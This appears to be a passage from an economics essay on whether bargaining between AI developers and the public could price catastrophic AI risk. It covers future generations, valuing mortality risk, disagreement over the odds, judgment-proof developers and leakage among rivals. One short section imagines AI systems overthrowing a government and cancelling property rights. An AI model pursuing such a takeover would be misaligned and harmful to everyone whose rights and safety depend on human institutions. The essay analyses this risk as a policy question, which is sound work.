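Krier does not offer his scheme as a way to manage catastrophes. He accepts that it does not address chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, because someone who intends to release a pathogen is not a market participant others can bargain with. He also worries that technology might reveal a "recipe for ruin", such as an easy way to make nuclear weapons, that would let one person threaten civilisation. "This is not an externality to be bargained over!" he writes. He leaves prevention to the state, which he says should prohibit actions that create catastrophic risks nobody can price.

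He does not directly discuss a lawful company that loses control of its own AI system. His argument about malicious actors does not apply to such a company, which has an address, assets and lawyers, and would probably be willing to negotiate. The danger it creates is a by-product of useful work, like the fumes from the delivery truck.

His argument about the size of the harm does apply to accidents. A pathogen that escapes from a careless laboratory can kill as many people as one that a terrorist releases. If a risk to civilisation is too large to price when somebody creates it on purpose, an accidental risk of the same size is probably too large to price as well.

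A defender of the scheme could still limit the exclusion to deliberate harm, since airlines and chemical plants also create small risks of death and people often accept small risks for money. The scheme would then have to handle a lawful developer's accident risks through the clubs, taxes and coalitions, which at the scale of humanity either fail or need an authority that can compel people to take part. So whether or not the exclusion covers accidents, a public authority would have to decide most of what Coase's two neighbours settled by bargaining.

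## Future generations, who cannot take part

An AI agent can bargain for a person only if it can learn what that person wants, and people who are not yet born have no preferences yet. They also cannot offer money, refuse consent, or sue a developer that breaks a promise. Free and instant communication would not help, because they do not exist to communicate with.

Bargaining with future generations once they exist does not work either, because by then the developer will have installed a safety measure or left it out. Anyone alive in 2150 will know that humanity survived, so a selfish person would see no reason to pay for precautions taken in 2026. Future people would have to commit to paying before the developer ran the risk, when they did not yet exist.

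### What the living would agree to

Suppose a safety measure costs $200 billion instead of $10 billion and again cuts the chance of everyone's death by 1 in 100,000. The 8 billion people alive would pay $10 each, or $80 billion in total, leaving a gap of $120 billion. Another 12 billion people paying the same amount would close it. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, that many people will be born in the next 92 years. Ignoring interest, the measure would pass if everyone born before about 2118 could contribute.

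Without future generations, a perfect bargain omits the safety measure no matter who holds the right, because the measure costs more than it is worth to people alive today. If the public holds the right, for example, the developer could pay each person $15 for permission to omit the measure and still save $80 billion.

This outcome is efficient as long as only the living count. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt (2013) distinguish two standards of efficiency for cases in which the population can vary. A-efficiency covers only people who are alive in both of the outcomes being compared, while P-efficiency covers all potential people, including the unborn. Selling permission is an improvement under A-efficiency, but not under P-efficiency if a lower chance of ever existing counts as a loss.

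Holdouts would have protected future generations by accident, because a developer that could not get all 8 billion living people to sign would have had to install the safety measure. This protection weakens as the living get better at bargaining with one another.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), describes reducing existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's entire future, as a public good that extends across nearly all generations. One person or one country pays too little for such a good because of free riding. A world government could overcome free riding by taxing everybody, but it would still gain only the benefit to people now alive, so in the example it would spend no more than $80 billion.

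The missing share could be enormous. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people at a time can live on Earth for another billion years, at least 10¹⁶ lives are still to come. He thinks these people would pay the present generation "astronomical sums" for a little more caution, but that "obvious transaction difficulties" prevent the trade. That phrase understates the obstacle, because even technology that lowers transaction costs cannot let people bargain before they exist.

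### The non-identity problem

Even if future generations could take part in the bargaining, it is unclear who they would be. The British philosopher Derek Parfit observed that each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so if your parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Any large change in how people live alters who meets whom and when they have children, and so eventually alters the whole population. Parfit asked how many of us could truthfully claim that we would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars. Advanced AI will probably change daily life at least as much, and a safety measure that delayed it by a year would also change who is born.

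Choices that affect who will be born raise the non-identity problem. Parfit illustrated it with a community that uses up its natural resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. The people who live in the bad period seem to have a complaint, but if the community had conserved its resources, other people would have been born in their place. As long as the people in the bad period have lives worth living, it is hard to say that the community made them worse off.

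An AI accident that humanity survived would raise the same difficulty. Suppose a developer omits a safety measure and the resulting disaster kills a billion people and leaves the world poor for two centuries. A woman born in 2150 who sued the developer's successors could not show that she would have been better off with the measure, because without the disaster she would almost certainly not have been born.

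A future person whose existence depends on whether a measure is adopted could not have bargained over it. In the proof of the Coase theorem, the public compares its welfare with and without a deal and pays up to the difference. This person exists in only one of the two cases, so she has no such difference on which to base an offer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* surveys the replies. Many philosophers give up the principle that a choice can be bad only if it is bad for someone. They instead compare how well people fare in each possible future, whoever those people turn out to be. This explains why the community should have conserved its resources, but it does not give any particular person a complaint to bring to a negotiation. The simplest version, which adds up everybody's wellbeing, also implies that a vast population with lives barely worth living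 could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives, a conclusion Parfit called repugnant.

Melinda Roberts, who wrote the entry, defends a reply under which an individual future person can still have a complaint. Before a choice is made, any given person has a tiny chance of being born, and that chance is about equal under every option. The careful option gives them better prospects because they would be better off under it if they were born. If she is right, which other philosophers dispute, unborn people do have something at stake individually. But a delegation that represented them would have to speak for everyone who might be born, and nearly all of those people never will be.

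### Whether extinction harms people who are never born

In Parfit's example, some people are born instead of others, but after extinction nobody is born at all. This raises the separate question of whether preventing people from existing harms them. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. If he is right, extinction is terrible because it kills 8 billion people, and the lives that never begin add nothing to the loss. The measure would then be worth $80 billion in total, and the living would be right to refuse to pay $200 billion for it.

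According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that we owe a justification to people who will be born, but not to people who could exist but never will. Applied to AI risk, this view has the awkward consequence that a developer would have to answer to later generations for endangering their living standards, but only to people alive today for endangering those generations' existence.

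Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. With today's population, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second would kill 80 million more. Parfit nevertheless thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years.

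People can share that judgement without believing that possible people have claims. Bostrom cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast project shared across generations, which matters to people much as their own futures do. Extinction would end the project. Bostrom adds that we may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us, and that many living people strongly want humanity to continue. People alive now hold all of these reasons, so the reasons can affect what they would pay.

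### Parents and other altruists

To buy the $200 billion measure, each living person would have to pay $10 for their own safety and another $15 for later generations. That does not seem impossible, since many parents spend far more than $15 on their children's future, though children already alive are counted among the 8 billion. The additional $15 has to come from concern for grandchildren and more distant descendants, or for humanity in general.

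The more distant a descendant is, the more people alive today share responsibility for them. Someone born ten generations from now will have up to 1,024 ancestors in the present generation. A precaution protects that person equally whichever ancestor pays for it, so each ancestor can leave the expense to the others. The precaution also protects everyone else's descendants, so altruists who care only about their own family line will free ride for the same reasons as selfish people.

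Altruists who care about everyone's descendants have a stronger reason to pay, but how much they give depends on their own feelings. If the living cared about later generations only enough to add $5 each, the total would be $120 billion and the measure would fail, however much it was worth to the unborn. Altruists also don't have to represent later generations faithfully, so a grandfather who accepts $15 to let the developer omit the measure can spend the money on himself.

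### Guardians

Howard (2011), in *The Value and Applicability of Bargaining in an Intergenerational Setting*, proposes that someone alive today, perhaps a government agency or an environmental group, could negotiate for future generations, much as courts appoint adults to speak for children. Howard is replying to economists, who usually dismiss bargaining across generations because one side is absent.

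Howard tested this in a model with two periods and one representative person in each. The first person's production pollutes the second period, while their research makes it more productive. Left alone, the first person does no research and ignores the pollution. A government intermediary can enforce the second person's rights and accept some pollution in return for some research. The result was much better for the two people together than no bargaining, and only slightly worse than taxes and subsidies.

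In Howard's model, guardians could help with pollution or the use of resources, but the model does not cover extinction, because its second person always exists to benefit from the research. The intermediary also has to know what that person wants and care about it. Howard concedes that politicians may neglect people who cannot vote for them, but points out that the same weakness would ruin a tax or regulation meant to protect the future. This is a fair defence of guardians when compared with other government policies, but it does little for Coasean bargaining, which was supposed to make such a well-informed and well-meaning government unnecessary.

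Actual institutions for future generations have had much less power than Howard's intermediary. Israel's parliament created a commission in 2001 to comment on bills that would affect later generations, and let it lapse after the first commissioner's term ended in 2006. Hungary elected a parliamentary commissioner in 2008 and merged the office into a general ombudsman's four years later. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review public bodies' decisions and recommend changes but cannot overrule them. None of these offices owned a right it could sell or had money to buy safety, and the living could weaken or abolish any of them.

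A guardian strong enough to bargain would still need to know what price to ask. An ordinary guardian can consider what is good for a particular child, but this one would have to decide how much possible lives are worth. A guardian who agreed with Narveson would put no value on the lives that extinction prevents. One who valued every possible life as much as a living person's would multiply $10 by Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives and ask for $100 quadrillion, hundreds of times what the world produces in a year. The government would therefore largely decide the negotiation in advance by choosing the guardian.

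If developers held the right to impose the risk, the guardian would also have to raise $120 billion. Future generations cannot provide that money today, but a state can borrow it and leave them to repay the debt.

### Debt that later taxpayers repay

*A World Climate Bank* (Broome and Foley, 2016) uses an analogy about two islands to explain how later generations could pay earlier ones. Smoke from Windward Island drifts over Leeward Island, and the wind is so strong that the Leeward Islanders can send nothing back. They cannot pay for cleaner air, so it seems that any cut in the smoke would leave the Windward Islanders worse off. If so, the outcome is efficient even though the smoke is an externality.

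Now suppose that the Windward Islanders regularly float gifts downwind. They can burn less, keep some of the gifts as compensation and leave both islands better off. The present generation similarly leaves roads, cities and other capital to its successors. It could build fewer roads and spend the savings on cutting emissions, without consuming any less. It could pay for AI safety in the same way. Later generations would inherit less capital but would be more likely to be born.

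Broome and Foley would finance the swap with bonds from a new international bank. Investors who bought the bonds would have less to invest in ordinary projects, and later taxpayers would repay the bondholders of their own time. Broome and Foley stress that this is not literally borrowing from the future, since the people on both sides of every loan and repayment are alive at the time. Instead, later generations would bear the cost by inheriting less capital.

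*Making Carbon Taxation a Generational Win Win* (2021), by Laurence Kotlikoff and four co-authors, models such transfers between overlapping, selfish generations. With the transfers, the best carbon tax could make every generation better off by the equivalent of 0.73% of its consumption. To share the gains equally, governments had to subsidise early generations by up to 1.2% of lifetime consumption and tax later ones by up to 8.1%. Without the transfers, people alive at the start were worse off by up to 0.84%.

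Debt could close the gap in the safety example if interest rates were low. At 1% a year, the interest on $120 billion is $1.2 billion. If the state collected $10 once from each of the 130 million people born every year, or from their parents, it would raise $1.3 billion a year, enough to pay the interest indefinitely. At 2%, each of them would owe about $18 for a measure worth $10.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there anything like green bonds for x-risk mitigation?*, asks whether Broome and Foley's scheme could pay for projects of this kind, leaving credit risk aside. But credit risk matters here because nobody repays a bond after human extinction, so the scheme works best when lenders think the danger it is meant to reduce is small. Lenders who put the chance of extinction at 1% a year would want about one percentage point more in interest, enough to turn the 1% loan into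 the unaffordable 2% one. The Stern Review, a British government study of climate economics, assumed only 0.1% a year, according to Bostrom, and that would barely raise the rate.

The borrower also has to last until the debt is repaid. Broome and Foley note that "long-term" in bond markets means about 50 years, while climate change will take 200 to 400. They would give the bank a claim on national tax revenues and make membership a condition of belonging to the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund, to keep countries from leaving. Such pressure may be necessary, but it has little in common with the voluntary bargain between Coase's two neighbours. The people who repay the debt also never agree to it. Later taxpayers would have to repay the $120 billion whether a living majority borrowed it for safety or for its own pensions.

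Broome and Foley recommend compensating the living because decades of climate talks have convinced them that governments will not accept a sacrifice. They do not think the living deserve this payment. If a victim pays someone who harms them every day to stop, both may gain, but the injustice remains.

In a reply printed with a 2022 version of *A World Climate Bank*, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius questions whether the scheme would spare everyone a sacrifice. The usual definition of efficiency requires the same people to exist in both outcomes, but climate policy changes who will exist. Broome and Foley therefore require only that present people lose nothing and that later people have at least as many resources as before. Arrhenius objects that a larger population could share the same total and live miserably. Whether to count resources in total or per head is a moral question, and appealing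 to everyone's self-interest does not avoid it. Preventing extinction is the extreme case, since the alternative is a population of zero.

### How much the living already have at stake

The exclusion of future generations may matter less in practice than in theory. Shulman and Thornley (2023), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, argue that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters even by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In their view, the case does not depend on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate such decisions. The economist Charles Jones also finds that the interests of living people could justify large spending on AI safety.

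Shulman and Thornley also object to one prominent longtermist argument because it would require the present generation to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. The same objection applies to the guardian's price of $100 quadrillion for a 1 in 100,000 reduction. No democratic government would pay anything close to that, and an advocate who asked for it might also lose support for the $10 billion measure.

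The living alone value that measure at eight times its cost, yet bargaining still fails to deliver it. The absence of future generations from the bargaining changes the outcome only for measures that cost more than the $80 billion the living would pay. While cheap precautions remain untaken, free riding and holdouts among living people are probably the bigger problem. But the supply of cheap precautions is limited, and a developer that had taken all of them could still pose a risk that only later generations would gain by paying to reduce.

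## Whether a catastrophe can be priced and compensation paid

The $10 that each person would pay for the safety measure, or accept to go without it, is a 1 in 100,000 risk of death multiplied by $1 million. Government agencies make the same calculation with larger figures. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now values a statistical life at $14.2 million. Multiplication works for a crash barrier because the barrier changes each driver's risk only slightly. But AI researchers often put the danger from AI at several percent, and multiplication gives the wrong price for a risk that large.

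### How the price of a risk grows

Consider a person whose wealth *w* gives them a utility, or level of wellbeing, of 10 − 1/*w* while they live. Death has a utility of 0, and *w* starts at 1, so the person begins with a utility of 9. If they accept a risk of death *r* in return for a payment *c*, their expected utility is (1 − *r*)(10 − 1/(1 + *c*)). Setting this equal to 9 gives the least they would accept:

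*c* = 9*r*/(1 − 10*r*).

If the person already faces the risk, a similar calculation gives 9*r*/(1 + 9*r*) of their wealth as the most they would pay to remove it. The table compares both amounts with a price that rises in proportion to the risk, all as shares of wealth.

| Risk of death | Proportional price | Least they would accept | Most they would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.009% | 0.009% | 0.009% |
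| 1% | 9% | 10% | 8% |
| 5% | 45% | 90% | 31% |
| 9% | 81% | 810% | 45% |
| 10% | 90% | No finite sum | 47% |

At a 10% risk, unlimited wealth would raise the person's utility only from 9 to 10, and a 90% chance of 10 is worth no more than the 9 they already had. The calculation ignores heirs. A miner may accept danger money partly because his family would inherit it, but extinction leaves no heirs, so ignoring them is more reasonable for this risk than for most.

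The limit on the risk of death a person would accept for money depends on how much good extra money does them. *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Hammitt and Treich, 2007) uses an example in which every dollar is worth as much to a person as the last. If otherwise sure to survive, that person would accept a 50% risk of death in return for doubling their wealth, and any risk short of certain death for enough money. Few people would take the 50% bet, so a lower limit seems more realistic.

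Limited wealth keeps the amount people will pay from growing in proportion to the reduction in risk. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, calculated what someone with $60,000 would pay if their statistical life were worth $10 million. They would pay $992 to lower their risk of dying that year by 1 in 10,000, close to the proportional price of $1,000. For a reduction of 1 in 100, they would pay $48,600, less than half the proportional price of $100,000. Hammitt found even $48,600 implausible, because paying it would mean extreme cuts in spending on things like housing and food.

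For large risks, people would demand far more to accept the risk than they would pay to avoid it. The person in the table would pay 47% of their wealth to escape a 10% risk, but no developer could afford to buy their consent to it. Who holds the legal right at the start would therefore matter far more than it did for a $10 safety measure.

A developer might avoid the part of the table where compensation rises steeply by asking for consent to one small risk at a time. Suppose 100 decisions each carry a 0.1% risk. Someone who judged each risk separately would ask for 0.9% of their wealth each time, or 91% in total. The combined risk is about 9.5%, for which the same person would want nearly 18 times their wealth. Very small risks may cost a developer nothing. In *Trying to Value a Life*, Broome (1978) supposes that people cannot tell a 1 in 10 million chance of death from no chance and so ask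 for no compensation. A government could then kill five people at random in a country of 50 million and count the cost as zero. Across 8 billion people, the same risk would kill 800 on average.

### Jones's estimates of how much to spend

Because willingness to pay stays finite, economists can still ask how much a society should spend to reduce a large risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, begins by comparing AI risk with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts believe the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. Jones treats the comparison as only suggestive, since the pandemic was short and 4% was not necessarily the right amount.

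His model has one representative person, who divides their income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk about ten years away. Spending more on safety means consuming less now, but it improves the chance of living out the rest of a long life. The best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries cautious figures, with an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. He sets the value of life at 180, because $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying these three figures gives a suggested spending level of about 1.8% of GDP.

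He then works out how effective spending is from more detailed assumptions. The risk is again 1%, but no amount of money can remove more than half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove only a quarter of it. The best policy is still to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or roughly $13,400 a year for each American. That would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk between 0% and 2% along with most of the other assumptions. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

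These figures give no weight to future generations. When Jones adds concern for a future population as large as today's, the main estimate rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. That assumption is still only modestly altruistic compared with counting all of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ possible lives.

Jones gives a strong reason to think that societies spend too little on AI safety, even if his exact percentages depend on guesses about what money can achieve. But he calculates the efficient level of precaution centrally, whereas bargaining was supposed to find it without such a calculation. His result is not a price that anyone would reach by bargaining, because his representative person both pays for safety and benefits from it. Nobody can hold out, free ride or hide a valuation, and there is no developer to negotiate with. He also does not expect private decisions to reach the efficient level. He calls the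 externalities of AI companies' actions huge, considers the outcome without intervention almost certainly inefficient, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

### Disagreement about the odds

Jones can assume a 1% probability of catastrophe and work out what it implies, but bargainers have to act on their own beliefs. Informed people's estimates of that probability differ enormously. Nobody can measure it the way neighbours arguing about a factory can measure its smoke, because such a catastrophe has never happened.

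In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. According to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, while the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. More recent forecasts also vary, partly because they concern different events:

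- For Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts considered an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly.
- A survey of 272 experts found a one-in-five chance that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026).
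- Among the individual estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the computer scientist Yann LeCun's is below 0.01% and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's is 99.9%.

Discussion does not necessarily narrow disagreement about the risk. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project that brought together 22 forecasters and experts with opposing views. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but neither group moved far towards the other. If such a catastrophe killed everyone, the person in the table would accept the sceptics' level of risk for a payment of about 1% of their wealth, but would refuse any sum at the concerned group's level.

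AI agents might disagree less than the people they represent. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. As Kauk notes, the answers probably reflect published surveys and other training data, so their agreement is weak evidence about the risk. Nor would this agreement settle the price, because in the table's example a 3.5% risk requires compensation equal to 48% of a person's wealth, while no amount would compensate for a 10% risk.

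A developer and a citizen could fail to agree even at much lower odds. Suppose the public has a right to be free of the risk, and a developer wants permission for the AI system that would earn it $12.50 per person. The developer thinks the chance of killing everyone is 1 in 100,000, so it considers $10 fair compensation. A citizen who thinks the chance is 1% would want at least $10,000, far more than the developer would earn, so no price satisfies both. Their failure to agree blocks a worthwhile system if the developer is right and a terrible deal if the citizen is right, and the negotiation gives no way to tell which.

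Disagreement about the danger is less of an obstacle if the developer holds the right to proceed. A citizen who fears a catastrophe would pay for a safety measure that the developer considers pointless, and the developer would accept the money. But citizens who share the developer's view would not contribute, and a developer that is paid to take precautions has a reason to exaggerate the danger.

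*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the odds of a civilisation-wide catastrophe from AI at between 10% and 25%. Building AI despite such a belief can be rational. In an example from AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), a developer thinks a new model has a 1% chance of being the dangerous one. Calling off the project would badly damage the developer's career, while most of the harm from extinction would fall on other people.

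Businesses often settle disagreements about risk with a warranty. A builder who is sure that a roof will not leak can promise to pay for any damage. The builder expects the promise to cost little, but it is worth a lot to a nervous buyer. An AI developer could similarly promise $1 million for each death that its system causes. If it believes the risk is 1 in 100,000, it expects the promise to cost $10 a person, while a citizen who believes the risk is 1% might value it at $10,000. The promise would let them reach a deal despite their different estimates, provided that the developer could pay and somebody could collect.

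### Payment after a catastrophe

A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would take 800 million lives. At $1 million each, the damages would come to $800 trillion, about seven times what the world produces in a year. A company worth $1 trillion could pay at most $1,250 for each person killed, and it would probably be worth much less after the catastrophe.

A company that cannot pay the damages a court could award is judgment-proof, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. Suppose a catastrophe that would cause $800 trillion in harm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and a $10 billion precaution would eliminate that risk. The expected harm is $800 billion, or 80 times the cost of the precaution. But the company can lose no more than $1 trillion, so its expected loss is only $1 billion, and it will not spend $10 billion to avoid that. It also has no financial reason to prefer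 a $1 trillion disaster to an $800 trillion one, because either would bankrupt it.

The figure of $800 trillion is low by American standards. The Department of Transportation values a life at $14.2 million, which would bring the total to more than $11 quadrillion. According to Reason, the judge Richard Posner put the cost of a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, including $300 trillion for pain and suffering.

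None of these sums would compensate the dead. In *Hand Rule Damages for Incompensable Losses*, Cooter (2003) accepts that money cannot make up for some losses, such as the death of a child, and proposes that courts base damages on how reasonable people respond to the risk of such a loss. This is a sensible way to encourage companies to be careful, but it works only on a company that could pay. Insurance, catastrophe bonds and punitive damages might make a developer bear more of the expected cost beforehand, but they could not compensate the dead either.

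After extinction, nobody could bring a claim, no court could hear it, and money would have no value. A developer's possible liability therefore rises with the number of deaths until it reaches everything the company owns, but falls to zero if nobody survives. A developer's warranty to pay for harm is worthless to a citizen whose main fear is extinction.

An AI takeover could have a similar effect even if everyone survived. Contracts, shares and bank balances have value because governments enforce people's claims to them. When a government falls, its successor may ignore those claims. In 1918 the Bolsheviks cancelled the Russian empire's debts, and foreign bondholders lost their savings. AI systems that overthrew a government could disregard every property right it had protected, including citizens' rights to compensation and to any money they had saved from an earlier deal.

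Governments could make property rights more secure by restricting what AI systems may do or by making the state harder to overthrow. A defender of bargaining could argue that they should do this first, but these measures would reduce the danger through public action before any bargaining began, so they do not show that bargaining could have reduced it.

### Payment in advance

The best reply to these problems is that developers could pay people before imposing the risk. Workers in dangerous jobs receive their extra wages whether or not an accident happens. If everyone received $12 for accepting a 1 in 100,000 risk, they could spend it straight away, without having to sue a bankrupt company or outlive a catastrophe.

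This works for small risks, but a developer could not afford to pay for large ones. A company worth $1 trillion that gave away all of it could pay each person on Earth $125. At $1 million per statistical life, that would buy consent to a risk of 1 in 8,000. The AI researchers' median estimate of 5% is 400 times as high, although it covers every company's systems and includes outcomes other than death. Borrowing against future profits would not raise much more, because the company's market value already reflects the profits investors expect.

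Broome also objects in principle to paying people in advance. He imagines a project that is certain to kill some people, whose names a computer has sealed in a box. While the box is closed, everyone will accept a modest sum for a small chance of death, but if somebody opened it, the people named inside would refuse any amount. The same people die in both cases, so Broome argues that paying them in advance merely exploits their ignorance.

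Hammitt and Treich show how information about who is at risk changes the price of consent. Suppose a project gives two people, both otherwise sure to survive, an average risk of death of 10%, and each dollar is worth as much to them as the last. If neither knows who is in greater danger, each will accept the risk for a payment of 11% of their wealth. If they learn that one of them faces a 20% risk and the other none, the first will want 25% and the second nothing, an average of 12.5%. A project that could pay an average of 12% could buy their consent before they found out but not afterwards, although the expected number of deaths is the same. A developer whose system might kill a tenth of humanity would therefore benefit from making its offer before anyone worked out which tenth was most at risk.

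This objection largely does not apply to extinction, which would kill either everybody or nobody, leaving no uncertainty about which people would be the victims. Broome could still say that people accept $12 only because they do not know whether the catastrophe will happen. But that argument seems too strong, because it would rule out payment for every risk of death, including risks people take willingly and with good information.

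Broome does not conclude that every project that kills someone is wrong. He compares money to roses, which could not compensate someone for a major loss in any number. That shows only that roses are a poor measure of large losses, and he thinks money is likewise "not long enough to encompass life and death". A project could therefore be worth a risk that no cash payment would persuade people to accept. Jones, for example, found in earlier work that relatively large risks from AI can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. A developer could then offer people longer lives instead of money, but if the medical advances depended on the system that creates the risk, it could not deliver them before exposing people to that risk.

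Once a developer has paid, it also has less reason to be careful, because making its system safer will not get the money back. The contract would have to specify the precautions the price was based on, and somebody would have to check that the developer took them. The penalty for breaking the contract, perhaps an order to shut the system down, would have to come before the catastrophe, because damages afterwards would be too late.

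## Rival developers, new entrants and agreements that must bind them all

Even a contract with strict penalties would bind only the developer that signed it, but the public's risk depends on what every developer does. If one slows down, its rivals can take the customers, researchers and computer chips it leaves.

### Paying one developer out of three

Suppose three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%. The public then pays Developer A to do half as much work, which halves A's risk. How much this payment lowers the total risk depends on what Developers B and C do.

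| What happens | Risk from A | Risk from B and C, each | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 1% | 1% | 2.97% |
| A halves its work, and B and C carry on as before | 0.5% | 1% | 2.48% |
| B and C take over the work that A gave up | 0.5% | 1.25% | 2.97% |
| B and C take over the work and also cut testing to get ahead | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3.46% |

If B and C take over A's work, the public has paid for nothing, and if B and C also test less than A did, the payment has increased the danger. Climate economists call this problem leakage, as when a carbon tax in one country drives factories to another.

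Leakage matters less for precautions that do not slow a developer down. B and C gain few customers when A adds a monitoring system, and A could publish its methods for them to copy. But slower precautions, such as months of testing before a release, give B and C time to win customers from A.

The public could try to pay all three developers to stop. Suppose each earns $20 billion a year, and a developer with no competitors would earn $60 billion. Once A and B have agreed to stop for $20 billion each, C will want $60 billion, which brings the total to $100 billion. The public can avoid this by making every contract lapse unless all three developers sign. If C refused, A and B would resume work and C would earn only $20 billion, so C should accept slightly more than that. Miceli and Segerson found this right to cancel very useful against holdouts, and it might well work among three companies.

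### Paying developers to stop attracts more of them

Paying developers not to build dangerous systems could also attract a fourth developer. Suppose the public pays $20 billion to anyone who could build such a system and agrees not to. A newcomer that can gain that ability for $5 billion would make a $15 billion profit by becoming a threat.

The economist Stanislaw Wellisz joked in 1964 that Coase's analysis "opens up magnificent business prospects", as Medema recounts. Another critic, Jerome Rothenberg, predicted a profitable industry selling protection from harm. Coase's defenders answered that extortion is inefficient only if it uses up resources, since a payment by itself only moves money between people. Coase excluded spending "solely to establish a claim" in his 1959 article but dropped the exclusion a year later. For AI, the exclusion would assume away most of the problem, because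 a company threatening to build a dangerous system would have to buy chips, hire researchers and perhaps train the system to be believed. Those steps are expensive and may themselves be dangerous.

Harold Demsetz, an economist who defended Coase, replied that competition among extortionists would drive the price of extortion to zero. Competition has that effect when a buyer can deal with one seller and ignore the rest. But the public would have to pay every developer able to cause a catastrophe, because it could not safely ignore any of them.

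A better defence is that the theorem requires those who can demand payment to form a closed class. The legal scholar Henry Smith pointed out that if transaction costs were zero, bargaining could close every class. The theorem would then hold, but in practice somebody has to keep newcomers out.

Chips offer the best chance of doing so, because training the most advanced systems takes enormous numbers of them and few companies can make them. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was ordering few of the best chips it could still buy under licence because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought China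 was probably many years behind. Even so, shutting a country out of the market gives it a strong reason to build a substitute.

Published model weights are harder to control, because anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify them without having signed any agreement. The cost of matching an existing system also falls. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a system that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $44 million in three years, even if chips did not get cheaper.

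Whether the class can stay closed therefore depends on which systems are dangerous. If only the newest and most expensive ones are, an agreement may need to bind only a handful of companies. If systems become dangerous at some fixed level of ability, more people will be able to build them every year, and no list of signatories will stay complete for long.

### Competition and the case for collusion

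Because buying restraint from outside is so difficult, one alternative is for developers to agree among themselves to slow down. The economist James Miller, who usually favours free markets, argues that competition could drive them towards a system that kills everyone even if they all saw the danger and were willing to earn much less to reduce it. A company that slows down falls behind its rivals. A researcher who resigns achieves little, because the company will hire a replacement, and progress slows only by the difference in their abilities.

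This argument is more convincing when applied to researchers than to chief executives. A chief executive who controls billions of dollars and thinks the work might kill them could spend much more of that money on safety, and nobody would immediately undo the decision. Investors can replace chief executives too, but only if they want to.

Anthropic's experience supports Miller. In 2023 the company promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026 it withdrew its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued. That November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and cited this decision. The withdrawal is some evidence that a company cannot easily keep a promise its rivals have not made. It is not conclusive,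 because a company that simply wanted to race would give the same explanation.

Miller suggests letting AI companies collude. Collusion normally harms customers by raising prices and slowing innovation, but he wants slower innovation here. He admits that the companies could become too powerful, or even use their position to take over the world.

Antitrust law is an obstacle in the United States to a pact among rival AI companies to delay their products. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and such a pact looks like one. A safety motive may not make it legal. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was itself harmful, and said that argument belonged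 before Congress. AI companies can still do some safety research together, and they can jointly ask legislators for a rule that binds all of them.

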